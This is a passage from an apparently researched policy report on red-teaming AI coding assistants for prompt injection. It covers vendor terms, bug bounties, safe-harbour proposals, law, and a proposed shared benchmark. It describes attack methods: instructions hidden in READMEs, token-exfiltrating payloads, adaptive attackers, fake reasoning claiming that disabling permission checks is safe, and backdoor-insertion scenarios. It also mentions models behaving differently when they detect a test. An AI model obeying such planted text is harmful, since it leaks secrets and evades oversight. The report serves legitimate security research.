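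Attack success rates on one model are a poor guide to those on another. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, adaptive attacks succeeded about three times as often against the open-weight models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 as against Sonnet 5, so a tester who tried only the open models would have greatly overestimated the danger to Sonnet 5 users.

A researcher can develop an attack payload on an open-weight model, where attempts cost little and don't risk an account ban, and then try it on Codex. If it works there, the finding is as valid as any other. If it fails, the result rules out only that payload, since a version tuned to Codex might still succeed. Researchers can also use open models to find out why an attack works, but only a closed model's developer, or a tester with similar access, can check directly whether that model has the same weakness.

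## Who has to permit a test

A researcher with a GitHub account and a Copilot subscription can run a prompt injection test in an afternoon. She needs no special access to the model, and probably nothing will stop her. Whether she is allowed to run the test depends on several companies' terms and on laws written long before coding assistants existed.

### One harmless instruction

Suppose she creates a public project on GitHub and hides an instruction in its README for AI assistants to add an empty file, `hello.txt`. She then asks GitHub's hosted version of Copilot, running one of Anthropic's Claude models, to fix a small bug in the project. If `hello.txt` appears among the changes, the injection worked. She steals nothing and uses only her own account.

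The researcher owns the project, so she can permit an attack on it. But the assistant runs on GitHub's service, so GitHub also has a say, both as the assistant's vendor and as the host of the planted text. GitHub promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its bug bounty policy, but it can't make that promise for other companies, such as Anthropic, which developed the model. The researcher may never have signed up with Anthropic, but its *Usage Policy* also applies to "end users of products or services integrating Claude".

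Strangers may also download the public project and open it in their own assistants, which may then add the file to their work. An empty file is only a nuisance, but nobody asked their permission. Making the project private avoids most of this problem, unless the test needs strangers to take part, as it would for an assistant that answers public bug reports.

The online shop's managers could authorize almost all of the penetration test, but no one can give every permission needed to test the coding assistant. GitHub and Anthropic can't waive each other's rules, and neither can consent for a stranger who downloads the project. The researcher would need fewer permissions if she ran an open-weight model in a harness on her own computer, but then she wouldn't be testing the product people use.

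### What the terms forbid

The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI did not list either ban among that version's changes, so both are probably older. The policies don't define either term, and "unsolicited safety testing" could mean testing OpenAI's models without an invitation or using them to test somebody else's system. The policies also allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits, in a passage mainly about training rival models. A researcher who measures how often Codex follows planted instructions could reasonably call that benchmarking, but OpenAI could reasonably call it unsolicited safety testing.

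Individual users outside Europe also agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which forbid them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or extract output automatically. A script that runs one attack 200 times and saves the replies comes close to breaking the second rule. OpenAI can suspend a user's account for breaking the terms, but the user can appeal.

Anthropic forbids users to bypass its products' guardrails without prior authorisation, including by instructing a model to produce harmful outputs. It gives "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples. The `hello.txt` test may fall outside this ban, since an empty file is hardly a harmful output. But the ban also covers interfering with a product's restrictions in general, and a model's resistance to planted text is arguably one of those restrictions. A more realistic test, with a payload that asks for a dummy password,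 would be harder to defend.

Anthropic makes an exception for security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but the exception applies only to the part of its policy about breaking into computers. Anthropic therefore clearly lets a researcher use Claude to attack her own web shop, but it is much less clear whether she may attack Claude itself.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that they differ substantially. Someone who wants to run the same attack on assistants from all five companies has to work out what each company permits.

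### What the bug bounties cover

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its rules usually also give them permission to look for those flaws. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's public programme covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, including Claude Code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email instead. The rules don't mention prompt injection by name. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) explicitly excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

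In practice the companies have paid bounties for some reports of prompt injection. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes attacks by the researcher Aonan Guan that made coding tools on GitHub leak access keys and other secrets. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so people running older versions had no warning.

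Anthropic also rules out damage that occurs when a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and another program then executes one of those files. It considers that the user's responsibility. An attack like the one by Liu and colleagues, in which an assistant wrote a malicious command into a program file, might therefore earn no reward.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws. The program covers third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for them. Researchers whose tests involve MCP, a standard way of connecting an assistant to outside tools, must also obey the terms of any third parties involved, so OpenAI's permission doesn't replace theirs.

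The attack has to work at least half the time. This rule makes it easier for staff to reproduce each report, but it excludes less reliable attacks, which a criminal could still use by trying them on many victims.

Bounty rules also suit finding flaws better than measuring how often an attack succeeds. Anthropic asks researchers to go no further than is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and to avoid tools that generate a lot of traffic. One successful run may be enough for that proof, but estimating a success rate can take hundreds of runs. If a researcher's payload works on the third attempt and she repeats it 400 times to estimate that rate, she may lose the protection that covered her first three attempts.

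Anthropic also wants researchers to wait for its written confirmation before disclosing a flaw. To join its separate programme for jailbreaks, researchers must apply and, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement may be a reasonable condition for early access, but it makes the programme a poor route for anyone who wants to publish a comparison of products.

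### The 2024 proposal

Much of the current debate goes back to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), in which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that developers' rules against misuse also deterred honest testers. They proposed a safe harbour, an advance promise that protects researchers who follow stated rules.

Longpre and colleagues rely mostly on experience for their evidence. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. The case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out everyone who was too worried to start, and that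 OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. This suggests that not knowing what would trigger a ban hurt researchers more than frequent bans did.

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, gives up copyright claims over any protections they bypass, and waives conflicting terms of service. If someone else sues the researchers, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith.

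The technical part protects the researcher's account. Even if the company has promised not to sue her, she can still lose her account, which she also needs for her other work. The company would therefore make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, have independent reviewers consider applications for access, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

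In return, researchers must test only the systems in scope, promptly report what they find, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt systems or violate anyone's privacy. If they come across other people's data, they have to stop, report it and delete their copies. The researcher with the `hello.txt` project could easily meet these conditions, as long as she keeps the project private.

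Longpre and colleagues also examined the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024:

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Appeals process found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | No |
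| Cohere | No safe harbour, but stress testing allowed if reported | No |
| Google | None | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

OpenAI added model safety to its rules after reading a draft of the proposal, which suggests that developers can change these rules quickly when they want to.

### What has changed since

A 2024 version of OpenAI's bug bounty rules promised safe harbour for research on model behaviour, even though the programme generally didn't pay for it. This separation is useful because a company can decline to pay for a finding and still protect the person who found it. But a year after the original proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) then offered developers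 legal wording they could copy and plans for shared flaw reporting.

Anthropic's wording on good faith has hardly changed. In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic still offers safe harbour only to people who "in our sole determination" made a good-faith effort, though it says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines.

The main new attempt at a common standard is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced in January. Organisations that add it to their programmes promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim.

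Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, the protection covers probing a model's behaviour, bypassing its safety measures and testing its robustness. An organisation shouldn't decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. These terms would satisfy the condition that Longpre and colleagues cared about most. They cover the legal part of the 2024 proposal much better than the technical part, since HackerOne's list of commitments doesn't include keeping a researcher's account open.

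The weak point of HackerOne's AI safe harbour is adoption. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, by default in new programmes, but organisations must opt in to the AI version. Neither the announcement nor the guide names an organisation that has done so. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour. The field for it is empty in the platform's record of Anthropic's May policy.

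CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which for some members is as little as five to ten hours a year.

Even if many organisations adopted the promise, the researcher would still have to collect several permissions, because it applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If Anthropic adopted it, she would still need GitHub's consent to test Copilot.

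### What the law adds

In the United States, the main law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Under that ruling, a researcher who uses her own Copilot account on her own project probably isn't hacking, even if she breaks the terms of service. It is harder to say what counts as an off-limits part of a language model, and Longpre and colleagues warn that the law on attacks against AI models is complicated. They also note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that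 the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged". It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to promote security or safety. The policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it. Longpre and colleagues think guaranteed protection against criminal charges may require a statute.

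The definition also leaves it unclear whether much behavioural testing is covered. If a planted file makes an assistant send out a dummy password, that looks very much like a security flaw. But a study of how often an assistant falsely reports that it has run the tests may involve no attacker and no vulnerability. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and said HackerOne had asked for further guidance. The company introduced its own safe harbour partly because that guidance hadn't come.

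Copyright law can also restrict testing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights, who advises on these exemptions, had concluded that an exemption wouldn't help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. The refusal therefore doesn't mean that testing a model breaks copyright law, but it leaves researchers dependent on the companies' terms.

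State legislators have so far concentrated on developers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none contained a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. Michigan's bill, for instance, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". This requirement would place no duty on researchers, but it would give developers a reason to block or suspend anyone whose work resembles an attack.

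Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for US law, so a researcher elsewhere can't assume it would protect her. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and an American company's promise not to sue doesn't bind a British prosecutor. The promise may still help her as evidence that the company had authorised what she did.

### Could a safe harbour shelter attackers?

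A developer that promises not to act against researchers may end up protecting an attacker who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, and the developers' terms suggest they take it seriously. OpenAI makes exceptions to its rules for specific partners, case by case, and Anthropic requires prior authorisation. Their caution is understandable in a year when one report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict two models.

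The objection is fairly weak when applied to the legal promise. The protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who steals customers' data or sells an exploit has broken the rules, so the company can still sue. The promise doesn't prevent criminal prosecution either. OpenAI's promise not to sue over its terms of service seems unlikely to lead anyone to steal who wouldn't have done so anyway.

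Protecting accounts is riskier, because the company has to act before it knows the outcome. If it leaves a suspicious account open because the owner claims to be doing research, an attacker gains time.

Longpre and colleagues propose pre-registration to address this. Researchers would give the company their names, institution, account key, topic and timeline before they start. When the company's monitoring flagged an account, it would look for a matching form and could suspend the account if there was none. Otherwise, it would check that the institution is recognised, that the violations fit the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. If it still had concerns, it could suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who answers within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

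Under this scheme a company never has to keep a suspicious account open, which largely answers the objection but also makes the protection rather weak. The scheme would also do little for people who look for bugs without the backing of a university or laboratory. Someone who steals a registered key could pass as the researcher for as long as the attacks resemble the research plan. Longpre and colleagues concede that others may weigh the risks differently and that the question needs more empirical study.

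Tests like the one with `hello.txt` should be among the easiest to approve. The researcher can register her account, her project and any mock server in advance, and the developer can check its logs against the form. Her payload is harmless even if the attack works.

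## What shared tests and rules could supply

Even with every permission, the researcher with the `hello.txt` project would learn little that others could use. Another researcher would choose a different project, payload and number of attempts, so nobody could compare the two results. A shared test would fix these choices in advance. It could be quite small, and much of it already exists in separate pieces.

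Suppose an independent laboratory wants to test version 4.2 of an imaginary coding assistant called Heron. All the numbers given for Heron are also invented.

### Setting up the test

The laboratory first needs a copy of Heron that won't change during testing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that a result describes a configured system, made up of the model, the harness, the environment and whoever delegates the work. Anyone can install an old version of a harness, and developers offer dated snapshots of many models through their APIs. Filters are harder to freeze, so Heron's vendor would have to promise to keep version 4.2 and its filters available and unchanged for perhaps six months.

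The laboratory then picks ten open-source projects and three ordinary tasks for each: fix a bug, add a feature, and run the tests. Heron does all 30 tasks five times with nothing planted and completes 120 of the 150 runs. These clean runs keep an assistant from scoring well just because it is incompetent. The experiments with Codex on 20 GitHub projects are a good model for this part of the test. But nobody maintains an agreed set of projects and replaces it before vendors learn it.

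The payloads contain instructions to do something harmless and unmistakable, such as creating an empty file outside the project or sending a dummy access token to a mock server. Each run has its own token, so the laboratory can tell which payload worked.

Antivirus software has had a harmless standard target since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file, named after the European institute that helped create it, is a string of 68 characters that also runs as a program and only prints a message. Antivirus vendors agreed to treat it as a virus, so anyone can check that a scanner is switched on without handling real malware. The file has probably lasted because it tests so little. Every vendor can pass, and a pass doesn't measure how many real viruses the scanner would catch.

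Coding assistants could use an equivalent, one public sentence that all vendors agree their filters will flag. A company could paste it into a file to check whether its filters and alarms react. The sentence would be useless for measuring resistance, since models would soon recognise it. Resistance tests need markers that look like ordinary data and change from run to run.

### Attacking the imaginary assistant

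An independent party writes 20 payloads that no vendor has seen, and the laboratory tries each on all 30 tasks. Heron follows the payload in 12 of the 600 runs, or 2%.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, already uses hidden prompts in AILuminate, its benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. The original version had 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden for official tests. OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and gives testers shared terms for sorting payloads, but it is not a test. Nobody independent of the companies under test yet keeps a secret, regularly renewed set of attacks for complete coding assistants.

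Next, an adaptive attacker gets 50 attempts at each of 30 goals and may rewrite the payload after every failure. It reaches nine goals, or 30%. The attacker should be a named model with fixed instructions, so that the next assistant faces the same one. Researchers have published many methods for adaptive attacks, but each group chooses its own attacker and budget. Any fixed attacker will also become weaker relative to real ones. When the laboratory upgrades the attacker, it should retest an old assistant to show how much of any change in results comes from the upgrade.

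All the runs use a network that connects only to the model, a package server and the mock server. AISI's Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations, provides much of what the runs need. It can run an agent's commands in containers or virtual machines and record each step. The tester chooses the sandbox, and the choice matters because some sandboxes isolate an agent better than others.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products, partly by counting how many of 14 features linked to past kernel attacks and container escapes a program inside the sandbox could reach. The count was 11 for the product based on ordinary containers, and 7, 11 and 12 for the three based on small virtual machines. A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it. Still, "we used a virtual machine" is too vague for a test report. The version also matters,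 because some products adopted updates to their underlying software immediately, while others were at least 471 days behind.

The last piece is a standard reporting sheet. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark that uses Inspect, comes close to a model for one. It gives the exact identifier of each of its five models, the randomness setting, the limit of 500 messages per run and the system message, if any. Those details also show what the benchmark leaves out, since its agent is a plain loop that calls tools and not a product anyone installs. Heron's sheet might look like this:

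| Entry | Heron 4.2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Dated model snapshot, harness 4.2, default permissions and filters |
| Clean tasks completed | 120 of 150 runs (80%) |
| Secret payloads obeyed | 12 of 600 runs (2%), all from two of the 20 payloads |
| Task completed and attack failed | 450 of 600 runs (75%) |
| Adaptive attacker | 9 of 30 goals (30%), up to 50 attempts each |
| Runs answered by a different model | None |
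| Containment | Checks passed before the run, no outside connections |

The note about the two payloads means that two kinds of attack worked on a fifth of the tasks and the other 18 never worked. The vendor therefore knows which attacks to address first, but the 600 runs are far from independent. The adaptive result is imprecise because it covers only 30 goals. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 17% to 48%, so if attackers achieved 12 goals against a rival, the rival would not be measurably worse than Heron.

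The sheet has no overall score. Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't compute one for sandboxes because users weigh the measurements differently, and they never count an inconclusive result as a pass. Both rules would also suit tests of AI coding assistants.

The whole test takes at most 2,250 runs. If each run takes three minutes, 20 computers would finish in under six hours. Writing new payloads and checking the results would take people much longer.

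### What public contests already provide

The closest thing to a recurring shared test is a series of contests that the security company Gray Swan runs in partnership with government institutes and AI developers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest held in March and April 2025, which the UK's AISI sponsored with several laboratories. The prize pool was $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and experts at AISI could review appeals. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. Most broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

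The later contest analysed by Dziemian and colleagues concentrated on indirect injection, and 15 of its 41 scenarios involved coding. It drew 464 participants and offered $40,000. The organisers copied real open-source projects and started each scenario in the middle of a conversation taken from a real coding assistant. The attacker wrote one piece of text in the scenario, such as a comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. In one type of scenario, the attacker tries to get the assistant to add a backdoor while it fixes a bug for a user. The most successful strategy overall was to plant fake reasoning that the model might treat as its own. One example was the claim that starting Claude with its permission checks off would create a "minimal permissions sandbox".

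Attacks in coding scenarios succeeded 2.51% of the time, compared with 4.82% in scenarios with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is because the realistic coding transcripts resembled material from the models' safety training. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't concentrate on a brand they disliked or thought weak.

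These rates are better evidence than most, because skilled people with money at stake kept changing their attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives the same reason for valuing contests over attacks fixed in advance. But the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages real attackers rarely have. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Each attack was judged once, and many winning attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. Participants chose where to spend their time, so they did not spend equal time on each model. A company could learn from the contest that Claude Opus 4.5 was hard to attack, but not whether Claude Code would have kept the company's password secret.

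The next big contest addressed that question more directly. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a $300,000 challenge that ran until 2 November, with new scenarios every week. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and the models in the public contest had their guardrails on. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the targets were production agent harnesses. If Gray Swan publishes the number of attempts on each product and the settings used, the results could fill in much of Heron's sheet for real assistants, but clean tasks and equal attack budgets would still be missing.

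### How earlier shared tests fared

Security vendors have argued about fair tests for decades. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, brings together antivirus vendors and testing companies but doesn't test products itself. Under its standard, a tester announces a test in advance, publishes the plan and lets vendors comment on their results. AMTSO then states whether the tester followed the rules. This gave vendors a fair hearing and let readers see how a test was done.

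It also led to a lawsuit in 2018, when the testing company NSS Labs accused AMTSO and three vendors of conspiring to keep products away from testers who didn't follow the standard. NSS Labs later dropped the case. Whether or not the allegation was true, people will always suspect a standards body full of vendors of deciding who may test the vendors' products. The suspicion would be stronger for coding assistants, because a vendor can cut off a tester's account.

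MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, began evaluating security products in 2018. Its staff imitate a known group of attackers step by step and publish what each product detected, without scores or rankings. Vendors pay to take part. The evaluations produced detailed public evidence that few buyers could have gathered themselves, but after each round several vendors picked the figures that suited them and announced that they had won.

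Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks then stayed out of the 2025 round for large organisations, saying they wanted to put the effort into their own products. That is plausible, because preparing for such a test takes engineers away from other work, but their absence left buyers without results for three of the biggest vendors. Heron's test should therefore need as little from the vendor as possible. A laboratory can buy an ordinary subscription, run everything except the frozen copy, and write "not frozen" on the sheet.

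### Checks before a run and reports after it

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a list of ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term. Much of its advice on isolation and rehearsals matches Anthropic's practices. It also recommends that testers send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and, where possible, use infrastructure they discard afterwards.

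Rashidi describes two existing tools for such a rehearsal. SandboxEscapeBench plants known weaknesses in containers to see whether a model can find and exploit them. SandboxEval probes a test environment for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. Before Heron's first run, the laboratory could use tools like these, check for an open internet connection and try the dummy token on a real service. It could also set off the alarm on purpose, and it shouldn't start the test if the alarm fails to stop the run.

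The guidance is less helpful about incidents in tests like Heron's. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that gets past its operator's limits. A footnote treats actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, since an adversary asked for them. So if a planted payload made Heron send real data to a stranger through a connection left open, that would not count as a control incident, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction makes sense for investigators who want to know why a model misbehaved, but a shared test needs a simpler rule requiring testers to report any effect outside the test environment, whoever caused it.

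Near-misses are also worth reporting, because other laboratories may use the same contractor or faulty package server. The guidance defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without causing one. An open connection discovered before the first run could be an example. For organisations whose assistants come under attack, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample playbook for detecting prompt injection.

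None of this is mandatory. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes legally requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", a document the developer would have to write before releasing a frontier model. Google took about two months to confirm Gemini's break-ins publicly. Under such a rule, an agency might have known in July. The definition would probably exclude most leaks from coding assistants, which each harm a single company.

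*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone and want outside auditors to examine the controls. A simple connection alarm would be a start for Heron.

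### Who sees what

The shared test could have levels of access, as Gray Swan's contests already do. In the public arena, anyone can attack models that have their guardrails on. According to Kahn, the company also runs private arenas, sometimes using models without guardrails, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

To test Heron, anyone could use the projects, the harmless markers and the reporting sheet. After a run, registered researchers could also learn which filter reacted and which model answered. Only a few vetted testers would see the secret payloads or use Heron without its safeguards. The payloads should stay confidential, but testers should be free to publish their results, because a tester who can't publish a bad score is of no use to buyers.

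Testers' findings must also reach everyone they affect. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported a plugin flaw that affected four products. Attack wording that works on one model often works on others. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one template described the model as being inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Yet each company received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while AISI and CAISI received all of them.

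*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a remedy for this kind of gap. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form, covering the versions affected, what went wrong and whom it could harm. Developers would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, with legal protection for the reporter, and a coordination centre would pass each report to every company and agency concerned. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has been such a centre for ordinary software since 1988.

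A report on Heron might record that one payload extracted the dummy token in 6 of 30 runs under default settings. Unlike a CVE record, the form can cover a tendency that doesn't come from a faulty line of code. Sharing the report is risky because each additional recipient could leak the attack, or fix its own product and leave a slower competitor exposed. The usual safeguard is a common publication date. If a weakness is still unpatched by then, the centre could publish the rate and the affected versions but withhold the payload's text.

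### Gaming, theft and money

Heron's vendor will try to do better on the next test, so the laboratory has to find out whether Heron has become safer in general or only against the old payloads. Suppose version 4.3 obeys the old payloads in 3 of 600 runs, down from 12 for version 4.2. The laboratory then tries both versions on 20 new payloads, and version 4.2 obeys in 14 runs and version 4.3 in 13. The vendor has made Heron better at resisting the old payloads but hardly any better at resisting new ones. The laboratory can make this comparison only if version 4.2 is still available, which is the best argument for freezing it. The adaptive attacker provides another check because it writes new payloads for each version.

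A vendor could also recognise the laboratory's traffic and make Heron more cautious during the test. Testing through ordinary accounts and on realistic projects makes this harder but can't rule it out. If Heron became too cautious, it would also complete fewer clean tasks. Some gaming would remain, and the sheet should never serve as a certificate of safety.

Stored secret payloads could also be stolen. Harmless markers give little protection, because a thief can keep the persuasive wording and replace the request for an empty file with a harmful one. Stolen attacks lose some of their effectiveness on other models but can still be useful to criminals. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 winning attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. They published only 95 attacks, all against an open-weight model and none of which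 had worked on a closed one.

It is safest for the laboratory to store few attacks at a time. It could use each set for one round of official results, keep it just long enough to compare the next version, and then give it to the affected vendors and delete its own copy. The adaptive part of the test needs no stored attacks, but its logs need the same protection as the stored sets.

Money seems to be the smallest problem. Not counting staff and computing, prizes averaged about $3 per successful attack in the spring 2025 contest and under $5 in the one on indirect injection. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI now offers up to nearly $172,000 for a single exceptional flaw, about as much as the spring 2025 contest's prize pool.

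Keeping a test current also seems possible. According to Reflection's report, the indirect injection contest had run six times by August 2026. A fixed test can become too easy almost at once. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. An injection test stays difficult for longer if its attacker improves along with the targets. Finding skilled attackers may be harder than finding money. The best attacker in Gray Swan's first contest was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill and that fewer people can and will do it.

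The main difficulty is finding a neutral organisation to run the tests. Gray Swan works for the companies whose models it tests, and Anthropic proposed the contest in which its own models did best. Hiding the model names makes favouritism by the participants unlikely, but a buyer may still wonder who chose the scenarios. MLCommons is a consortium whose members include AI companies. AISI has the skills, but in September it nearly lost its early access to new models at another government's request.

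The US centre, CAISI, has become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It evaluates models and helps industry write voluntary standards, but its remit also includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which will not reassure a foreign vendor. NIST also has an industry-led initiative on agent standards. It is meant to produce standards, open-source protocols and research, but none of these commits anyone to testing products every few months.

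The contests suggest a division of labour that could work. Vendors would pay a fixed fee into a common fund before each round, a testing company would run the attacks, and public institutes in more than one country would hold the payloads and decide appeals. Vendors could neither choose the payloads nor stop publication. They could still leave, as three left MITRE's evaluations. Large buyers could discourage this by asking for the sheet before signing a contract, much as the payment card industry made penetration tests a condition of doing business.
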